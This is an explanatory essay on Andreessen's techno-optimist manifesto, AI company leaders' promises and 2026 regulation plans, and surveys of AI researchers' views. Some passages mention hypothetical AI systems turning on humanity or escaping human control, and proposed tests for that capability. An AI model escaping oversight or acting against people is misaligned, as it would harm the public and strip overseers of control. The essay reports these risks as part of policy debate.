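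Andreessen lists 56 "patron saints of techno-optimism" in place of references. Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, two of e/acc's founders, come first. The list also includes Adam Smith, Ray Kurzweil, Andy Warhol, Land and John Galt, the hero of Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*. The most controversial choice is Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian poet who founded Futurism in 1909 and co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto a decade later. Andreessen adapts a passage in which Marinetti called poetry a violent assault on unknown forces, replacing "poetry" with "technology".

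### Is technology the only lasting source of growth?

Economists broadly agree that growth in output per person depends on technology in the long run. In the standard model, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, output depends on labour, capital (such as machines and buildings) and the level of technology:

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is technology, and one-third is a common estimate for capital's exponent. Doubling every worker's equipment raises output per worker by only about 26 per cent, and the next doubling costs twice as much for the same percentage gain. Equipment also wears out, so investment alone eventually stops producing growth. Improvements in technology have no such limit, and Solow credited them with about seven-eighths of the growth in American output per hour between 1909 and 1949.

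But economists calculate A as whatever growth remains after counting labour and capital. It therefore includes honest courts, better schools and better management as well as inventions, and Andreessen credits technology with all of it. New technology also depends on people, so progress may slow if populations shrink, unless machines take over some of the research. Andreessen's argument therefore depends on AI more than his list of three sources suggests.

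Andreessen also exaggerates past growth. In the June essay he writes that humanity has raised its standard of living "on the order of 10,000X" in 4,000 years. Starting from $2 a day, that increase would bring income to $20,000 a day, or more than $7 million a year. Average world income is roughly $60 a day, adjusted for local prices, or about 30 times $2. Income figures miss some improvements, such as antibiotics, which is a reason to distrust any single multiple.

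### Hayek's argument and its limits

Andreessen's claim about markets comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, another of his patron saints. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek asked readers to imagine that tin has become scarce. Its price rises, and users worldwide economise on it or switch to something else without having to know why. A planner would have to collect facts about every mine, factory and substitute. People know many of those facts only from experience, and the facts would have changed before the planner could act.

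This is a strong argument against officials deciding which AI products companies should build, but prices carry information only about things that people buy and sell. A factory owner pays for coal and labour but not for the damage smoke does to the neighbours' lungs, so the factory's goods are too cheap and it makes too many of them. Hayek accepted this in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), where he wrote that the price system cannot deal with factory smoke or some effects of deforestation, and that a competitive economy can have laws restricting poisons and working hours.

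Rules can even make use of scattered knowledge. In 1990 the US Congress limited the total sulphur dioxide that power stations could emit and let their owners trade permits. The owners, who knew their own equipment, worked out where cuts would be cheapest. Emissions fell at a lower cost than forecasters had expected.

Andreessen argues that inventive societies are cleaner. He contrasts them with the Soviet Union, where irrigation largely drained the Aral Sea, and this example does show that abolishing markets does not end pollution. He adds that Americans emit less carbon per person than a century ago, "even without nuclear power". But nuclear plants have supplied about a fifth of American electricity for decades. The population has also roughly tripled since then, so total emissions, which determine the effect on the climate, have more than doubled.

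Technology often solves the problem, but sometimes only after a government has acted. American carmakers began fitting catalytic converters to most new cars in 1975 because the Clean Air Act of 1970 required cleaner exhausts. Few drivers would have paid extra to clean the air for everyone else. Andreessen's examples of problems that technology solved include starvation and pandemics. Foundations and governments paid for the crop breeding behind the Green Revolution, India subsidised the fertiliser and guaranteed grain prices, and public health authorities ran the vaccination campaigns that eradicated smallpox. Andreessen does accept a role for public spending, since he says markets generate the wealth to pay for things like basic research and welfare programmes.

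Farrell (2023), in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, finds it odd that Andreessen invokes Hayek. Hayek attacked what he called the "religion of the engineers", the belief among followers of the French thinker Henri de Saint-Simon that a technical elite should remake society. Farrell thinks Andreessen has revived this religion with markets in place of the state. A defender can answer that customers are free to refuse a company's products, whereas citizens could not refuse the Saint-Simonians' plans. This difference is important, but the freedom to refuse does not protect people whom a product harms even though they never bought it.

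### Do innovators keep only 2 per cent?

Andreessen writes that the creators of a technology capture about 2 per cent of its economic value, which makes innovation in a market "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". The figure comes from the Yale economist William Nordhaus, whose *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005) studied the extra profits that American firms outside farming earned from innovation between 1948 and 2001. The NBER's summary, *Who Gains from Innovation?*, gives his overall estimate as 2.2 per cent. Innovators keep about 7 per cent of the gains at first, and competition reduces their share by about a fifth each year.

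Suppose an invention is worth $100 a year to society forever. The inventor's profits start at $7 a year and shrink at a rate of 20 per cent a year. Economists count future money at less than its face value. At a discount rate of 9 per cent, the profits are worth 7 / (0.09 + 0.20), or about $24 today, and the whole benefit is worth 100 / 0.09, or about $1,111. The inventor's share of the benefit is about 2.2 per cent.

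This is an average over half a century, and the share that innovators keep varies widely. A better weather forecast helps many people who never pay the forecaster, while a company with a patented drug can charge for every dose. AI companies will keep little of the benefit if they go on matching one another's models and cutting prices. They could keep much more if one pulled far ahead, or if AI replaced workers and the money once spent on wages went to the AI's owners. If the innovator's initial share were 30 per cent and shrank by only 5 per cent a year, the same calculation would give the innovator about 19 per cent.

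Based on his estimate, Nordhaus thought that buyers of technology shares in the 1990s had made the same mistake as an alchemist who learns to make gold from lead. The alchemist expects to grow rich at today's gold price, and forgets that gold will become cheap once others learn the method. In an example in the NBER summary, technology companies would have had to keep 90 per cent of the gains from their innovations to justify a $6 trillion rise in their value, which is close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000.

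Andreessen calls AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone", and he invests in AI companies. This is consistent with believing the 2 per cent figure, because a small share of an enormous gain is still a fortune. But investors who pay high prices for AI companies are betting that those companies will keep much of the value they create. The a16z Show's *Marc Andreessen on Evaluating Founders and AI's Consumer Surplus* (2026) forecasts that 99 per cent of AI's value will go to others, according to a published summary of the episode.

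Even if the figure holds for AI, it does not show that most people will gain. Nordhaus used productivity statistics, which leave out most pollution and count a dollar saved by a billionaire the same as one saved by a poor family. Markets may also produce too little innovation if innovators keep only a small share of the benefits. An inventor who can keep only $2 of a $100 benefit will drop a project that costs $3, which is why many economists favour public funding for research. *What a Bargain!* (2004), a post on the free-market economics blog Cafe Hayek, repeats Nordhaus's suggestion that innovators work for so little because they overestimate their chances.

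### Intelligence, wages and danger

To support the claim that intelligence is the strongest lever, Andreessen cites research showing that more intelligent people tend to do better at work, earn more and live longer. Some of those advantages are relative. If everyone became more intelligent, people would make more discoveries, but they could not all have better jobs than their neighbours.

Andreessen also expects AI to raise wages. He argues, correctly, that machines make goods cheaper and that people spend the savings on other things, which creates new work. This contradicts what many people assume, that there is a fixed amount of work to do and any job a machine takes is lost for good. He also appeals to David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still gains by hiring one, because typing would take time away from surgery.

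The principle depends on the surgeon's time being scarce. If companies can cheaply run more copies of an AI, its time is not scarce in the same way. If an AI could do an accountant's yearly work for $1,000 of computing, employers would pay an accountant little more than $1,000 for the same work. Andreessen replies that prices would also fall close to zero, so even low wages would buy a great deal. This may be true of software and medical advice, but AI does not make more land in cities where people want to live.

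Andreessen says 300 years of history prove that technology raises wages. Wages did rise over the whole period, but some generations waited a long time. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Farrell, drawing on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, argues that workers share in the gains only when they can organise and find allies.

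The conclusion that slowing AI would cause deaths also depends on AI being reasonably safe. In the June essay, Andreessen dismisses the fear that AI might decide to kill people as a "category error". He writes that AI is mathematics and code, that it has no goals because it is not alive, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. But a program can pursue a goal without being alive. A chess program has no desires, yet it reliably works towards checkmate and blocks its opponent's plans.

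The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a rebuttal to the June essay. Andreessen had assured readers that people build and control AI, and Patel pointed out that the scientists who built the Chernobyl nuclear plant did not want it to melt down. Andreessen responded by blocking him on Twitter.

Andreessen also objects that people who predict catastrophe offer no testable hypothesis. It is reasonable to ask for one, but his own views should meet the same standard. He believes more technology can solve every material problem, and no failure could refute this because he could always say the solution had not arrived yet.

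### Reception

Tobias Lütke of the online shopping company Shopify and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase praised the manifesto. James Pethokoukis, who writes the newsletter Faster, Please!, says in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism* that he could not find a word in it to disagree with. The statistician Nate Silver counted about 108 claims and agreed with 84 per cent of them, but he rejected the call for acceleration when it came to existential risk from AI.

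Andreessen describes techno-optimism as "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy" and denies being a utopian. In the *Fortune* article *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, Meyer (2023) rejects both claims. Meyer is clearly right about politics, because Andreessen names socialism and "statism" as enemies. Whether Andreessen is a utopian is harder to judge. He says people are flawed and change happens gradually, but he also hopes to make all physical goods as cheap as pencils and expects the planet to support 50 billion people.

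Some of the criticism came from other optimists. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, who calls himself a techno-optimist, says in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?* that optimism means working for a good future instead of declaring one inevitable. Andreessen partly agrees, since he ends his manifesto by quoting the physicist David Deutsch's view that the future is open. But that view fits poorly with his belief that technology and markets spiral "continuously upward".

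### Andreessen since 2025, and other investors

Andreessen has kept his main conclusions. In August 2025 he was still saying that AI is best understood as code, according to the notes to *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*, his conversation with James Ellis. His firm reissued its podcast episode about the manifesto on 1 January 2026. According to the notes to *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*, he told the podcaster Joe Rogan in May that AI's long-term effects would be overwhelmingly positive and that it would extend people's abilities more than replace them. The notes also cover AI "agents", programs that receive a goal and choose their own steps towards it. His claim that AI has no goals is harder to defend now that his industry sells agents.

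Andreessen has become more cautious about timing. *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (Andreessen Horowitz, 2026) summarises his view that utopians and "doomers" both expect change too quickly, given how messy a world of eight billion people is. In *Beyond P(doom)*, a June 2026 conversation with Navin Girishankar of the think tank CSIS, he argued that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional rather than technological. He mainly blames regulation, as he did in *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), which called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups. But if institutions are the main barrier, building better models faster will save fewer lives than his talk of murder implies.

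Horowitz makes the strongest claim for technology. Dong Jing quotes him in the Chinese-language report *顶尖风投a16z：顶尖人才涌向AI基建* as saying that enough infrastructure, essentially AI chips and money, can solve any problem. He was promoting the firm's new Machine Age Fund, which invests in that infrastructure.

In the June essay, Andreessen warns about such interests among supporters of AI regulation, whom he divides into "Baptists", who sincerely want to protect people, and "Bootleggers", who stand to profit from the rules. The terms come from Prohibition in the United States, when bootleggers grew rich because alcohol was illegal. He suspects that people paid to work on AI safety are Bootleggers. Investors who oppose regulation also stand to profit if they win. He concedes that exposing motives is not enough and that both groups' arguments deserve an answer. The same applies to his own arguments.

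Other investors share Andreessen's hopes but not all of his conclusions. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from Point Nine, a venture firm that also backs AI startups, agrees completely with the benefits he lists but rejects his dismissal of the risks. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and an early backer of OpenAI, calls himself a "bloomer" in his book *Superagency* (2025). He wants companies to release AI widely and improve it as users find faults, and he accepts some regulation.

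Vinod Khosla, whose firm invested in OpenAI in 2019, is as hopeful as Andreessen about free medical advice and tutoring for everyone, but the two disagree about work. Khosla expects AI to be able to do 80 per cent of the work in 80 per cent of jobs, and thinks governments may need to pay everyone a basic income. Andreessen writes that a basic income would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state". In March 2024 they argued in public over whether companies should let anyone download their most powerful models. Andreessen was in favour, and Khosla asked whether he would have open-sourced the Manhattan Project.

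## What do the heads of AI companies promise that advanced AI will do?

The heads of the largest AI companies promise cures for most diseases and very fast economic growth, and some also promise an end to scarcity. Most expect this to begin within about ten years. Marc Andreessen makes similar promises, but he dismisses the fear that AI could turn against people, which most of the company heads share. They build the technology anyway, arguing that somebody will and that careful people should build it first.

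### A century of medicine in ten years

Dario Amodei makes the most detailed promises. He worked in biology and neuroscience before moving to AI, and left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic in 2021. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes what the world might look like "if everything goes right" with AI.

Amodei dislikes the term AGI and uses "powerful AI" instead. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone on a task for weeks and can direct laboratory equipment through a computer. It would run as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could arrive as early as 2026. He measures the timelines in all his forecasts from the date it arrives.

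Amodei's central forecast is that powerful AI would deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. He bases it on what he calls the marginal returns to intelligence. In economics, a marginal return is the extra output from one more unit of an input. An air force with more pilots than planes gains little from another pilot. Extra intelligence likewise helps only until something else limits progress, and Amodei lists what might do so. Cells and animals take time to grow. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have many ideas but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are so chaotic that even a huge increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly. Laws, habits and governments are slow to change, and the laws of physics are fixed.

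Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, shows how much such limits matter. Suppose that a fraction f of a project's time is waiting that nobody can shorten, and that AI does the rest k times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f) / k)

If a ten-year project includes two years of waiting for experiments, f is 0.2. AI that did everything else 100 times faster would finish the project in about 2.1 years, a speed-up of 4.8, and even infinitely fast AI could achieve only a fivefold speed-up. A tenfold speed-up is possible only if waiting takes up less than a tenth of the time, which is hard to achieve in a field where one animal experiment can last months.

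Amodei answers that scientists can run many projects at once. Ten teams working side by side can make ten times as many discoveries, even if each discovery takes as long as before. This works only for discoveries that are independent of one another, as he thinks many, perhaps most, are. When one discovery depends on another, the delays add up, so he is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year.

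He also needs to show that more intelligence would bring more discoveries. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. But some of his evidence points to a shortage of willing funders rather than ideas. He notes that promising ideas often wait years for support, as the research behind mRNA vaccines did.

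New drugs must also pass clinical trials. Amodei thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any effect. He expects AI to design much better drugs and assumes about a year per drug, citing the Covid vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months. But those trials went quickly partly because the virus was infecting so many people. Researchers testing a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease have to wait for people to fall ill. In June 2026 Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he asked for reforms to speed it up. At that pace, a decade allows one attempt at each drug, but his forecast assumes a few, so it depends on regulators as well as on AI.

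### From cancer to world peace

Amodei applies this reasoning to five areas: physical health, mental health, economic development, peace and government, and work. He is most confident about health and less confident where the outcome depends more on how people behave.

In health, he expects people to be able to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, and to prevent Alzheimer's and most genetic disease. He thinks cancer deaths and new cases could fall by 95 per cent or more, and notes in support that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year. But at that pace, the death rate would fall by about 87 per cent in a century, and a 95 per cent fall would take about 148 years. Part of the past fall also came from people giving up smoking, which faster progress in biology would not repeat.

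Amodei suggests that the human lifespan could double to 150 years, since life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century. He acknowledges that this gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, often in childhood. Americans who turned 65 in 1900 could expect to live about 12 more years, compared with about 18 for those who turned 65 in 2000. Another century of similar progress would not bring people close to 150, so reaching that age would require a breakthrough against ageing.

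He expects the same speed-up in neuroscience, which would cure most depression, schizophrenia and addiction, and help people who are merely anxious or easily distracted.

Amodei is hopeful but not confident that AI will reduce poverty. He guesses that perhaps half of its health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. His "dream scenario" is economic growth of 20 per cent a year in the developing world. If income per person grew at that rate for ten years, it would rise in sub-Saharan Africa from $2,000 to about $12,400, close to China's today. If total output grew by 20 per cent a year and the population by 2.5 per cent, income per person would reach about $9,700. The East Asian economies that Amodei cites as a precedent grew by about 10 per cent a year, which would raise it to about $5,200.

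Amodei sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy or peace, because it can help dictators with propaganda and surveillance. He therefore wants a coalition of democracies to take the lead in AI, deny its adversaries advanced chips and share the benefits with countries that join. He finds the question of work hardest. He thinks people would still find meaning in friendship, games and difficult projects, but that AI will eventually be so capable and cheap that the present economy "will no longer make sense". He mentions a universal basic income as a possible part of a solution.

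Amodei writes that even if disease and poverty largely disappeared, humans would still be a threat to one another. He thus rejects the conclusion of the old utopian argument that Bernard Gendron described in 1977, which was that abundance would remove every major social evil.

### Altman, Hassabis, Musk and Zuckerberg

Sam Altman of OpenAI makes larger promises with less explanation. In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman (2024) wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Counting from the essay's publication on 23 September 2024, 2,000 days end in March 2030 and 3,000 in December 2032. VentureBeat quotes his list of what would follow, which includes repairing the climate, a space colony and "the discovery of all physics".

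Altman gave firmer dates in a later essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025. He predicted that AI systems capable of novel insights would probably arrive in 2026, which has happened at least in mathematics, and that robots able to do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027. He expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, after which, given good governance, people could in theory have anything else. He also expects the cost of intelligence to fall close to the cost of electricity. He puts the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, so at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, a dollar would buy the electricity for nearly 20,000 queries.

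Altman calls this "intelligence too cheap to meter". Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted in 1954 that electricity would be "too cheap to meter". Nuclear reactors worked, but they cost so much to build that customers still pay for every unit of electricity. AI also needs expensive infrastructure, in the form of chips and data centres, which Altman expects robots to build one day.

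Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In April 2025 he told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that AI might help end all disease within about a decade. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, he wrote that resources might stop limiting human progress. He also predicted an impact of perhaps "10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed". British output per worker rose 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840. Ten times that rise in a tenth of the time would mean growth of about 33 per cent a year for six years, so the phrase is better read as a slogan than as an economic forecast.

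Hassabis is more cautious than Amodei about dates. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* summarises a January 2026 discussion in which Amodei still expected AI at the level of a Nobel laureate in 2026 or 2027, while Hassabis gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by the end of the decade.

Elon Musk, whose companies make AI models and humanoid robots, promises an end to scarcity. In November 2023 he told Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, that a time would come when nobody needed a job and everyone had a "universal high income". Two years later he predicted that work would be optional within 10 to 20 years and that money would eventually stop mattering. Even then, people would need some way to allocate goods that remain scarce, such as houses by the sea.

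In a letter of 30 July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote that giving everyone a "personal superintelligence" to help with their own goals would matter more than abundance (Jackson, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg Says Superintelligence is 'Now in Sight'*). Windows Central quotes his criticism of rivals who want to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living on "a dole of its output". But personal assistants would not end competition between people, since two people who want the same job cannot both get it.

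| Leader | Promise | Date given | Stated conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei (2024) | Most diseases cured or preventable; possibly very fast growth in poor countries | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI, which might come in 2026 | Developers control the risks; democracies lead; governments and companies help poor countries benefit |
| Altman (2024) | Superintelligence, a repaired climate, all of physics | "A few thousand days" for superintelligence | Cheap computing power; widely shared benefits |
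| Altman (2025) | Abundant intelligence and energy | The 2030s | Solve alignment, then spread access widely; good governance |
| Hassabis (2025 and 2026) | An end to disease; possibly an end to limits on resources | About a decade for disease; AGI in "a few short years" | Time to reduce the risks; shared international standards |
| Musk (2023 and 2025) | Optional work and high incomes for all | 10 to 20 years for optional work | AI and robots keep improving |
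| Zuckerberg (2025) | A personal superintelligence for everyone | None, but this decade is "decisive" | Companies give it to individuals instead of using it centrally to replace workers |

Altman treats solving alignment as the first step, but no company has solved it yet. If conditions like this one aren't met, the benefits may not arrive, so these promises give little support to anyone who wants to skip the conditions and go faster.

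### Why people who fear AI build it

In January 2026 Amodei followed his hopeful essay with one about AI's dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which asks readers to imagine that a country of 50 million geniuses suddenly appears. Its citizens might turn on humanity, help terrorists or help a dictator seize power. Even if they stayed peaceful, they might put much of the world out of work, or change life so fast that societies could not cope. Amodei thinks the odds of avoiding all this are good if people act carefully. Musk is also building AI, though he has put the chance of it destroying humanity at 10 or 20 per cent.

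The argument that connects the hope to the fear has five premises.

1. Powerful AI is coming. The recipe is simple, mostly data and computing power, and the prize is worth trillions of dollars a year.
2. Nobody can stop everyone. If one company gave up, others would build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies gave up, authoritarian governments would carry on, and nobody could enforce an agreement.
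3. How things turn out depends on how the leading developers behave.
4. Careful developers at the front can study the most capable models, set standards that rivals copy and persuade governments to act.
5. A lead buys time, which careful developers can spend on safety.

Amodei concludes that careful people should build powerful AI first. His second premise resembles Guillaume Verdon's claim that resistance is futile, but Amodei bases it on money and military rivalry rather than thermodynamics.

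The main objection is that acting on the argument intensifies the race its supporters say they fear. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They helped found OpenAI that year. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI in 2021, partly because they wanted more attention to safety, and founded Anthropic. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and by July he had announced his own AI company, xAI. Each group thought it would be more careful than the existing developers, but together they added three competitors to the one leading laboratory.

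Defenders can answer that the race would have happened anyway. Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race, but the race began when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. This suggests that one company's restraint achieves little. But the founders of OpenAI, which did go ahead, had used the same argument.

Whether a careful company reduces the risk of catastrophe by joining the race depends on its chance of leading and on how much risk the extra competition adds, neither of which anyone can measure well. As an invented example, suppose the risk is 20 per cent if a careless company leads and 10 per cent if a careful one does. If a careful company joins and has a one-in-three chance of leading, the overall risk falls to about 16.7 per cent. But if the extra competition makes everyone rush and adds five percentage points to the risk whoever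 leads, the total is 21.7 per cent, and the careful company would have done better to stay out. Good intentions are therefore not enough to justify joining.

The fifth premise has its own difficulty, because a company that uses its lead to work on safety loses that lead. Amodei's solution is to stop authoritarian countries from buying advanced chips and the machines that make them. He thinks this would give democracies at most a few years to build AI more carefully, while ordinary laws restrained competition among their own companies. By July 2026, that lead looked small. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, had reached frontier-level performance. Amodei responded by asking for tighter controls.

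Amodei also has an obvious conflict of interest. Quartz said he delivered his January warning "from a podium built out of venture capital". He admits that money makes restraint difficult, and calls it "the trap" that AI is such a valuable prize that civilisation struggles to restrain it at all.

### What changed in 2026

The leaders still make these promises in their 2026 texts, but they spend much more time on what could go wrong. Amodei's view of work changed most. In 2024 he expected comparative advantage to protect jobs for a while, even slightly beyond the arrival of powerful AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he predicts that AI will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He argues that if AI is thousands of times more productive than a person, even the small cost of dealing with people could make them not worth employing.

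Amodei also expects extreme concentrations of wealth. Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year. In his example, an AI company that did a quarter of that work at a fifth of the price would take in $3 trillion a year. That fifth is far above William Nordhaus's 2 per cent, although the company would have to spend part of it on computing. Amodei concludes that governments will need to tax the winners.

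Altman's tone changed too. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) still imagined widespread flourishing but added that "this outcome is not guaranteed". TechRadar noted that the document barely mentioned AGI, which OpenAI was founded to build. The same month, Altman wrote in a post that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified" (quoted in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*).

Three of the leaders then published plans for regulation within five weeks. On 10 June Amodei proposed regulating the most powerful models like aircraft. Independent experts would test whether each one could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape human control, or automate AI research, and the government could block its release. In 2025 he had asked for little more than transparency, but he now thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. He cited Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model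 whose hacking ability had alarmed governments.

Altman's plan appeared in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he proposed an American-led body that would set standards, assess risks and provide access to AI for countries and companies that followed the rules. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as one model for the new body, which he said could guard against "unsafe racing". Reece (2026) quotes his view that citizens and their representatives, not AI companies, must make the rules.

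Hassabis followed on 14 July with a plan for a body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Companies would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could sell it in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the new body could coordinate a slowdown.

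Axios' *Behind the Curtain* notes that all three wanted outside testing and American leadership, but disagreed about who should have the final say. It also reports that critics fear regulatory capture, because the largest companies can afford a complicated approval process and startups may not be able to. Each plan also has practical problems. Inspectors can see an aircraft or a uranium plant, but not what a company is training inside a data centre. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety standards* finds only one incentive in Hassabis's plan for foreign companies to submit to American approval, which is access to the American market.

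According to SiliconANGLE, Altman warned in August 2026 that fear of AI escaping human control could help a few companies or people gain control of it. His worry also applies to the argument that careful developers should be the ones to build superintelligence, because people who believe that only they can be trusted with it have a reason to keep it from everyone else. Zuckerberg made a similar case for giving superintelligence to everyone.

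The greatest change was over how fast to develop AI. In January, Amodei called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". Semafor reports that by the end of July, OpenAI and Anthropic were backing a petition by 1,224 AI workers for regulation to "pace the frontier". Zuckerberg disagreed, and Amodei wrote about pacing again in a September essay. If governments can slow everyone at once, the second premise of the argument for building AI first is false, and careful people have an alternative to racing.

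## How common are these beliefs among people who build AI?

Most AI researchers who answer surveys expect AI to do more good than harm, but far fewer want companies to develop it as quickly as possible. No known survey has asked researchers or company staff whether they support effective accelerationism, so the number who do is unknown. Existing surveys reach university researchers more easily than the staff of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and the largest date from 2023 and 2024.

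### Hope and fear in the same people

In October 2023 the research project AI Impacts contacted people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and offered most of them $50 to take part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 responded, or 15 per cent of those with working e-mail addresses. The survey asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100 per cent among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad.

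Most respondents (68.3 per cent) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But 48 per cent of these optimists also gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. About a third of all respondents therefore held both views, a position closer to Dario Amodei's than to Marc Andreessen's. Among the pessimists, 59 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely good outcomes.

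Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that the survey may have been biased towards alarm. The survey's wording did affect some answers. Respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but did not give them an even chance of being able to take over every occupation until 2116, although occupations consist of tasks. Answers about extinction varied less, with medians of 5 or 10 per cent across three versions of the question. The invitations described the subject vaguely so that worried people would have no special reason to reply. According to the journal version of the survey paper, most groups responded at similar rates.

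*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) objects to asking researchers for probabilities because doing so treats them as forecasters. In June and July 2024, the team at University College London (UCL) e-mailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers and analysed 4,260 replies. The team reports a response rate of 7.6 per cent, counting everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the rival survey, puts the UCL rate at 4 per cent, roughly the share of people e-mailed whose answers the team used.

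The UCL respondents were also hopeful. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), 54 per cent saw more benefits than risks, 33 per cent saw a balance and 9 per cent saw more risks. When the team asked for their biggest worry about AI, only about 3 per cent named existential risk, while 11 per cent named malicious use and 9 per cent misinformation. This is consistent with the AI Impacts results, because someone can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

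O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey in which Luye Bao and colleagues grouped 2,352 AI scientists by how they rated AI's risks and benefits. The largest group, 41 per cent, saw high risks and high benefits. Only 21 per cent were simply positive. The 21 per cent figure is probably the best available estimate of how many researchers share Andreessen's general outlook, although the survey did not cover markets or regulation.

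Respondents to a smaller survey were much more pessimistic. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI, 51 per cent of whom expected its long-term effect on society to be negative. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and Loakman and Lin instead recruited through university e-mail lists, social media and industry contacts. Most respondents were European. The result is a reason to doubt that optimism is universal in the field, but it is too weak to overturn the larger surveys.

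### How many want to go faster?

AI Impacts also asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Of the respondents, 15.6 per cent chose "much faster", 22.8 per cent "somewhat faster", 26.9 per cent the current speed, 29.9 per cent "somewhat slower" and 4.8 per cent "much slower". In total, 38 per cent wanted faster progress and 35 per cent slower, in a group where about two-thirds expected more good than harm.

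Respondents were told to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so they did not have to worry about a rival company or country pulling ahead. Their answers therefore show what speed they would choose for the whole world. A researcher could answer "somewhat slower" and still oppose a slowdown by her own employer alone.

The 15.6 per cent who chose "much faster" is the closest figure to a count of accelerationists, but it probably overstates support for e/acc, because some of these respondents may also want strict safety tests. In the same survey, 70 per cent of those who answered a question about safety research wanted society to give it a higher priority.

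The UCL team found less support for a more strongly worded statement, that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". About 40 per cent disagreed and 29 per cent agreed. People who thought AGI was inevitable, about half the sample, were much more likely to agree. That fits the company heads' argument for building AGI first, but it could also be that people who want AGI soon find it easier to believe that it must come. Only 1 per cent said their main worry was that progress might stall.

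These answers may be out of date. Tech Brew points out that the UCL team finished before companies released "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Researchers can also change their minds quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, their estimate of when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, based on a 2024 survey, sums up the researchers' view as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

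### What company staff think

Of the UCL respondents, 77 per cent worked in universities or research organisations. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found that academics were more likely than others to answer a 2019 survey of conference authors. Many engineers who build commercial models don't publish, so they wouldn't be invited to any of these surveys.

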